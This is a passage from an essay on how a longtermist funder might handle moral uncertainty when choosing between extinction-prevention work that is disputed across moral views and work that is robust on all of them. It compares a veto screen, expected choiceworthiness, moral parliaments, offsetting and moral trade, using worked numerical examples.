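Funders may also wait for each other to pay. Sempere describes two funders who agree on the best project but disagree about the second best. Whoever holds back longer lets the other pay for the best one and keeps her own money for something else. If several funders drop alignment because each expects the others to cover it, it may go unfunded.

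Robust grants are replaceable too. Many people who don't care about the far future want to prevent dictatorship, so some of the funder's new grants may only free other donors to spend their money elsewhere, which would lower b and raise the loss. Rethink Priorities leaves such effects out of its current model because it lacks data on what each funder would otherwise have done. It expects these effects to be smaller in poorly funded fields, where fewer donors can step in. That favours the most neglected robust projects, such as research on who should control resources in space.

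### If AI arrives soon

The loss could be larger if very capable AI arrives within a few years, because much robust work takes a long time to have an effect or concerns decisions that will come late. MacAskill accepts that this often makes early work worth much less, but he thinks that in many cases the work could lose 90% of its value and still be worth a great deal.

In the third case, a 90% reduction would lower the value of robust work from 20 millionths to 2 millionths. If disputed work kept its full value, the share lost would rise from 11% to 80%.

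But disputed work takes time too. Sempere's benchmark is funding for PhD students, who may not finish their training before the most dangerous systems exist. If short timelines cut the value of disputed work by 50% and the value of robust work by 90%, the loss would be 63%. If they cut both by the same proportion, the loss would stay at 11%.

The effect therefore depends on which projects the funder would choose. Work to stop a small group from using AI to seize power must succeed before the group acts, so it is at least as urgent as alignment research. Work on worst-case safety for the next generation of AI models can also produce results quickly. MacAskill adds that some opportunities to influence the future will close early, which makes early work on them more valuable.

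Short timelines also make it harder to reduce the loss by saving resources for later. MacAskill suggests that many people who want to improve the future should build up savings or skills now and use them when there are better projects to support. A funder who expected good robust projects to appear in ten years could hold back part of her budget until then, but this won't help if the decisions that matter come in three.

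## Ways to accommodate rival views that cost the totalist less

The screen doesn't account for how likely each moral view is to be right or how much is at stake under that view. Other methods account for some of this, and most of them would let the funder keep at least part of her disputed work.

In an example with invented numbers and linear returns, spending the funder's whole budget on disputed work produces a result worth +10 on the total view and −1 on a suffering-focused view. Spending it all on robust work produces a result worth +2 on each. Screening out disputed work therefore makes the result 8 units worse on the total view and 3 units better on the suffering-focused view.

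### Weighing the views by their probability

The funder could treat doubts about ethics the same way as doubts about facts. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option on a given moral view. She multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each view by the probability that the view is right, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. If she gives the total view 80% and the suffering-focused view 20%, disputed work scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1, or 7.8, and robust work scores 2. She would spend everything on disputed work, as she would if she gave the total view any probability above about 27%.

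This sum assumes that a unit of value is the same size on both views. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that the result can depend on this assumption. They compare four people at wellbeing 50 with sixteen people at wellbeing 25. The four are better by 25 on the view that average wellbeing matters, and the sixteen are better by 200 on the view that total wellbeing matters. If the two views are equally probable, the sixteen have the higher expected value. But the average view doesn't fix the size of its unit, and multiplying all its values by a million reverses the ranking.

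One remedy is to find something the two views agree about and give it the same value on both. For example, the total view and a view that counts only people now alive can agree on the value of helping someone now alive. The remedy works less well for a suffering-focused view that gives happiness some value but considers preventing suffering a thousand times more important. If the funder gives happiness the same value on both views, far more is at stake on the suffering-focused view, so it will usually win. If she gives suffering the same value on both, the total view will usually win, because it values happiness far more and so has higher stakes overall.

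The method's main defect is that a very unlikely view can determine the choice if enough is at stake on it. Greaves and Ord show that as the number of lives involved grows, the method increasingly selects the option that is best on the total view, even if the funder thinks that view improbable and most of the other views conflict with it. Suppose a policy would give each of the eight billion people now alive the equivalent of a second happy life, but would raise the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. If survival would lead to 10^16 future lives, the policy loses about a trillion lives in expectation on the total view. Under this method, someone who is 99% sure that only people now alive matter should still reject the policy, because 1% of a trillion is ten billion, which is more than the eight billion lives gained.

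Greaves and Ord expect some readers to treat this as a reason to abandon the method, and they have some sympathy. Gloor objects that the method would leave downside-focused views with almost no influence. This objection seems too strong, because the amount of suffering at stake also grows with the number of lives. The result therefore still depends on how the totalist compares the units.

### Letting the views bargain

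Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and vote on what to do. Bostrom offered this as a metaphor and admitted that it was "a bit under-determined".

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes a voting rule for imaginary delegates. They bargain in the belief that a lottery will choose the winning option, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group might then get its way, so the majority has a reason to offer it something. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk of choosing one that almost nobody supports.

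In the funder's parliament, 80 delegates represent the total view and 20 the suffering-focused view. If they fail to agree, they expect a lottery worth 8.4 on the total view and −0.4 on the suffering-focused view. Spending 80% of the budget on disputed work gives the same figures, so with only two kinds of work and linear returns the delegates have little to bargain over. That changes if there is a more cautious version of the disputed work, worth 9 on the total view and −0.2 on the suffering-focused view. Both groups prefer it to the lottery, so they could all agree to vote for it. It would fail the screen because −0.2 is still a harm, and it would also lose on expected choiceworthiness, where it scores 7.16 and the original version scores 7.8.

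Some donors divide their money between moral views according to how likely they think each one is. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this attractive but show that it can go wrong. In their example, a woman is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which opposes bringing people into existence. She gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, and the two gifts cancel out. On both views it would have been better to give everything to a charity that supplies malaria bed nets. Delegates representing the two views would have chosen the bed nets if they could bargain. The funder could make the same mistake by paying one group to promote space settlement and another to campaign against it.

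The parliament's main defect is that its results depend on rules nobody has settled. If the fallback were the screen instead of a lottery, the suffering-focused delegates would start with a result worth 2 and reject any mix of the original two kinds of work that included disputed work. Newberry and Ord also describe a problem with voting. With three equally likely views, two thirds of the delegates might prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, so the funder's choice would depend on which pair she considered.

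The size of the agenda also matters, because delegates who decide one grant at a time cannot concede a grant they care little about in exchange for one they care about a great deal. Having them settle every decision of the funder's life at once would solve this, but no real person could work out what the delegates would decide.

### Compensating for the harm

Gloor recommends funding work against s-risks to offset some of the expected harm from preventing extinction. In the example, the funder could spend two thirds of her budget on disputed work and one third on robust work. On the suffering-focused view, this split is worth 0 because the harm and the good cancel out. On the total view, it is worth about 7.3, compared with 2 under the screen.

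She could do better by choosing compensation specifically for the other view. Suppose some s-risk work is worth 6 on the suffering-focused view and only 1 on the total view. Spending a seventh of her budget on it would then cancel the harm, and the whole portfolio would be worth about 8.7 on the total view.

A suffering-focused adviser could complain that 0 is a poor result when the screen would have given 2. The funder could reply that the result would have been −1 without any accommodation. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, points out that a deal between two people has a natural baseline in what they would do without it, but that one person's choice under moral uncertainty has no such baseline. The adviser and the funder therefore disagree about what the suffering-focused view is entitled to, and neither is making a mistake.

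The funder could partly answer the complaint by more than compensating for the harm. Ord describes a man who wants to fly from Boston to Paris but worries about climate change. He flies and pays to offset twice the carbon, which leaves both him and the climate better off than if he had stayed home. If the funder splits her budget equally, the half spent on robust work does twice as much good on the suffering-focused view as the half spent on disputed work does harm. This split is worth 0.5 on that view and 6 on the total view.

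The main problem with offsetting is that she has to know how much harm to offset. If the disputed work did three times as much harm as she thought, her two-thirds split would be worth about −1.3 on the suffering-focused view, and nobody can predict suffering in the far future well enough to rule out an error of that size. The offsetting work also counts as compensation only if she would not have funded it anyway. But if a view treats the disputed work as worthless rather than harmful, offsetting requires nothing of her, while the screen still removes the work.

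### Trading with people who hold other views

Expected choiceworthiness and the parliament address the funder's own doubts. If she wants to get on with other donors, she could also make a deal with them. Ord calls exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views "moral trade". In his example, a vegetarian who cares most about animals agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty, in return for a friend who cares most about poverty giving up meat, and both think the world is better as a result.

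The screen resembles one half of such a trade. The funder gives up 8 units to improve the result by 3 units on the suffering-focused view, and she gets nothing back. Donors who hold that view could offer her something worth more than 8 units to her while giving up less than 3 by their own standard. If they can't, a smaller deal might still work. The cautious version of her project is only 1 unit worse by her standard and 0.8 better by theirs, so they would need to offer her something worth more than 1 unit to her while giving up less than 0.8.

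Trade is especially useful when donors would otherwise undo each other's work. Ord imagines two donors, one planning to give $1,000 to oppose a gun control bill and the other planning to give $1,000 to support it. They agree instead to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like. In 2012, a website called Repledge tried to arrange such swaps between donors to the main American political parties, but it closed before any took place, presumably for legal reasons.

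The main obstacle to such deals is trust. Donors can check each other's receipts, but it is much harder to know what each would have funded without the deal. A funder who asks for something in return for dropping a disputed project may never have intended to fund it, and even an honest funder may not know what she would have done. Ord thinks this problem is smallest for short agreements between people who know each other, so a deal covering one year's grants would be a sensible start.

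People might also start doing things others dislike in the hope of being paid to stop. And a trade can harm people who had no part in it. If the funder stopped funding protection against engineered pandemics in return for work on digital suffering, both donors might be satisfied, but everyone else would be less safe.

The table applies these methods to the original two kinds of work, with an 80% probability for the total view.

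| Method | Share for disputed work | Value on the total view | Value on the suffering-focused view | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screen | 0% | 2 | 2 | Ignores probabilities and stakes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 100% | 10 | −1 | High-stakes views dominate |
| Moral parliament | 80% | 8.4 | −0.4 | Unsettled rules |
| Offsetting | 67% | 7.3 | 0 | Relies on estimates of harm |
| Double offsetting | 50% | 6 | 0.5 | Relies on estimates of harm |
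| Moral trade | Depends on the deal | Above 10, counting what she gets in return | Above −1, counting what the other side gives | Requires trust |

### The case for a veto

Every method except the screen depends on the funder's own estimates of probabilities or harms. She has a motive to get these wrong, since a low estimate of the harm lets her keep the projects she likes best. The screen's veto reduces the risk that she deceives herself in this way.

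Other people can also check a veto more easily than an offset, because they need little more than a list of her grants to see that she is respecting it, whereas they would have to agree with her about the far future to confirm that she has offset the harm. Baumann writes that differences over extinction have sometimes caused tension among longtermists, and that infighting is a common way for movements to fail. Under a veto, rival groups can share money and research without monitoring one another.

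Humility is another reason for a veto, but a veto protects the funder against only one of two possible irreversible mistakes. If she helps a civilisation spread across the galaxy and the suffering-focused view turns out to be right, nobody will be able to undo the expansion. Dropping work that would have prevented extinction could also be a mistake, and just as permanent.

Some of the people a veto would protect do not ask for one, which also weakens the argument from trust. Baumann, who has written at length on reducing suffering, says he does not consider efforts to prevent extinction "uncooperative", because people with many different value systems share an interest in them. He adds that human survival could reduce suffering if aliens with worse values would otherwise settle space.

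Even Gloor thinks that preventing extinction can be part of a fair compromise. He thinks it is sometimes acceptable, or even rationally required, to do something that is bad on one plausible view if the gain on others is large enough. A good shared portfolio would contain few projects that harm one side without benefiting the other much more. A project worth +10 on one view and −1 on another would seem to meet that standard if the units are roughly comparable.

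The funder could reasonably accept the narrow screen for the sake of good relations, since it reduced her impact by only a fraction of a percent in the earlier calculation. The broad screen could eliminate most of her impact, and these arguments do not seem strong enough to justify that.

### Leaving the decision to our descendants

Some longtermists think the funder need not settle the moral question now, because people can still choose extinction later but cannot reverse it. If she is unsure whether survival is good, she can help humanity survive and let wiser descendants decide. Bostrom has argued that keeping this option open is very valuable, and MacAskill has suggested that people could later let humanity die out or, more realistically, reduce its numbers. Gloor reports that some people think this argument makes preventing extinction a top priority for anyone who gives even a 1–20%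 probability to views on which creating good futures matters most.

Gloor thinks people greatly overrate the value of leaving our descendants able to change course because, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argued, descendants wise enough to do so would seldom need to. He worries more about futures in which compassionate people never gain control, or in which events pass a point of no return before anyone notices.

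*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis in philosophy, makes the same point. For the option to change course to have value, our descendants must be able to use it, and they must want to if the future looks bad. Suppose both conditions hold in 20% of futures, and that without a change of course 2% of those would turn out badly, compared with 25% of the rest. The option would then prevent only about one in fifty of the bad futures. These figures are invented, but the proportion will be small whenever wise and capable descendants would rarely face a bad future in the first place.

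Gloor grants the argument some force. Our descendants will know more than we do and may discover something that changes how they see the risks, and some danger will remain even after long reflection. He concludes that option value makes preventing extinction noticeably more important, but not a top priority for someone who thinks creating good futures is unlikely to matter so much.

The option is also worth more if our descendants are wise and able to cooperate, which robust work can help achieve. It is worth very little after an AI takeover, even if humans survive, because they would no longer be able to choose. So the argument supports some of the work that both screens keep, but also the work against takeover that the broad screen drops.

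### Which views get a veto

If suffering-focused views can veto a project, other plausible views should be able to as well, and together the vetoes may rule out every option. Newberry and Ord describe a diner who must order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She is unsure whether to count the welfare of humans only, of vertebrates, or of all animals, or whether eating pork is forbidden. Every dish is wrong on at least two of these four views, so if each view had a veto, she could order nothing. Newberry and Ord think expected choiceworthiness and the parliament would both favor the curry, because none of the four views counts strongly against it.

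Common-sense morality creates a similar problem for the funder. Most people would be appalled by a foundation that knew how to lower the risk of everyone dying and refused to pay for it out of respect for a view that few people hold. The screen can't account for this objection to leaving a project out, because it only removes projects. If the advisers applied their rule to whole portfolios, suffering-focused views would rule out every portfolio that included work to prevent extinction, common-sense morality would rule out every portfolio that neglected it, and she could fund nothing.

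The advisers could answer that in common-sense morality, failing to help is usually less serious than doing harm. Gloor also thinks that very few moral positions imply extinction would be acceptable, but few imply that preventing it should be the top priority, so a modest amount of spending might satisfy most people. But the screen rules out even that. The advisers might then say that one funder can leave the problem to others, but this is true only as long as the others have not adopted the same screen.
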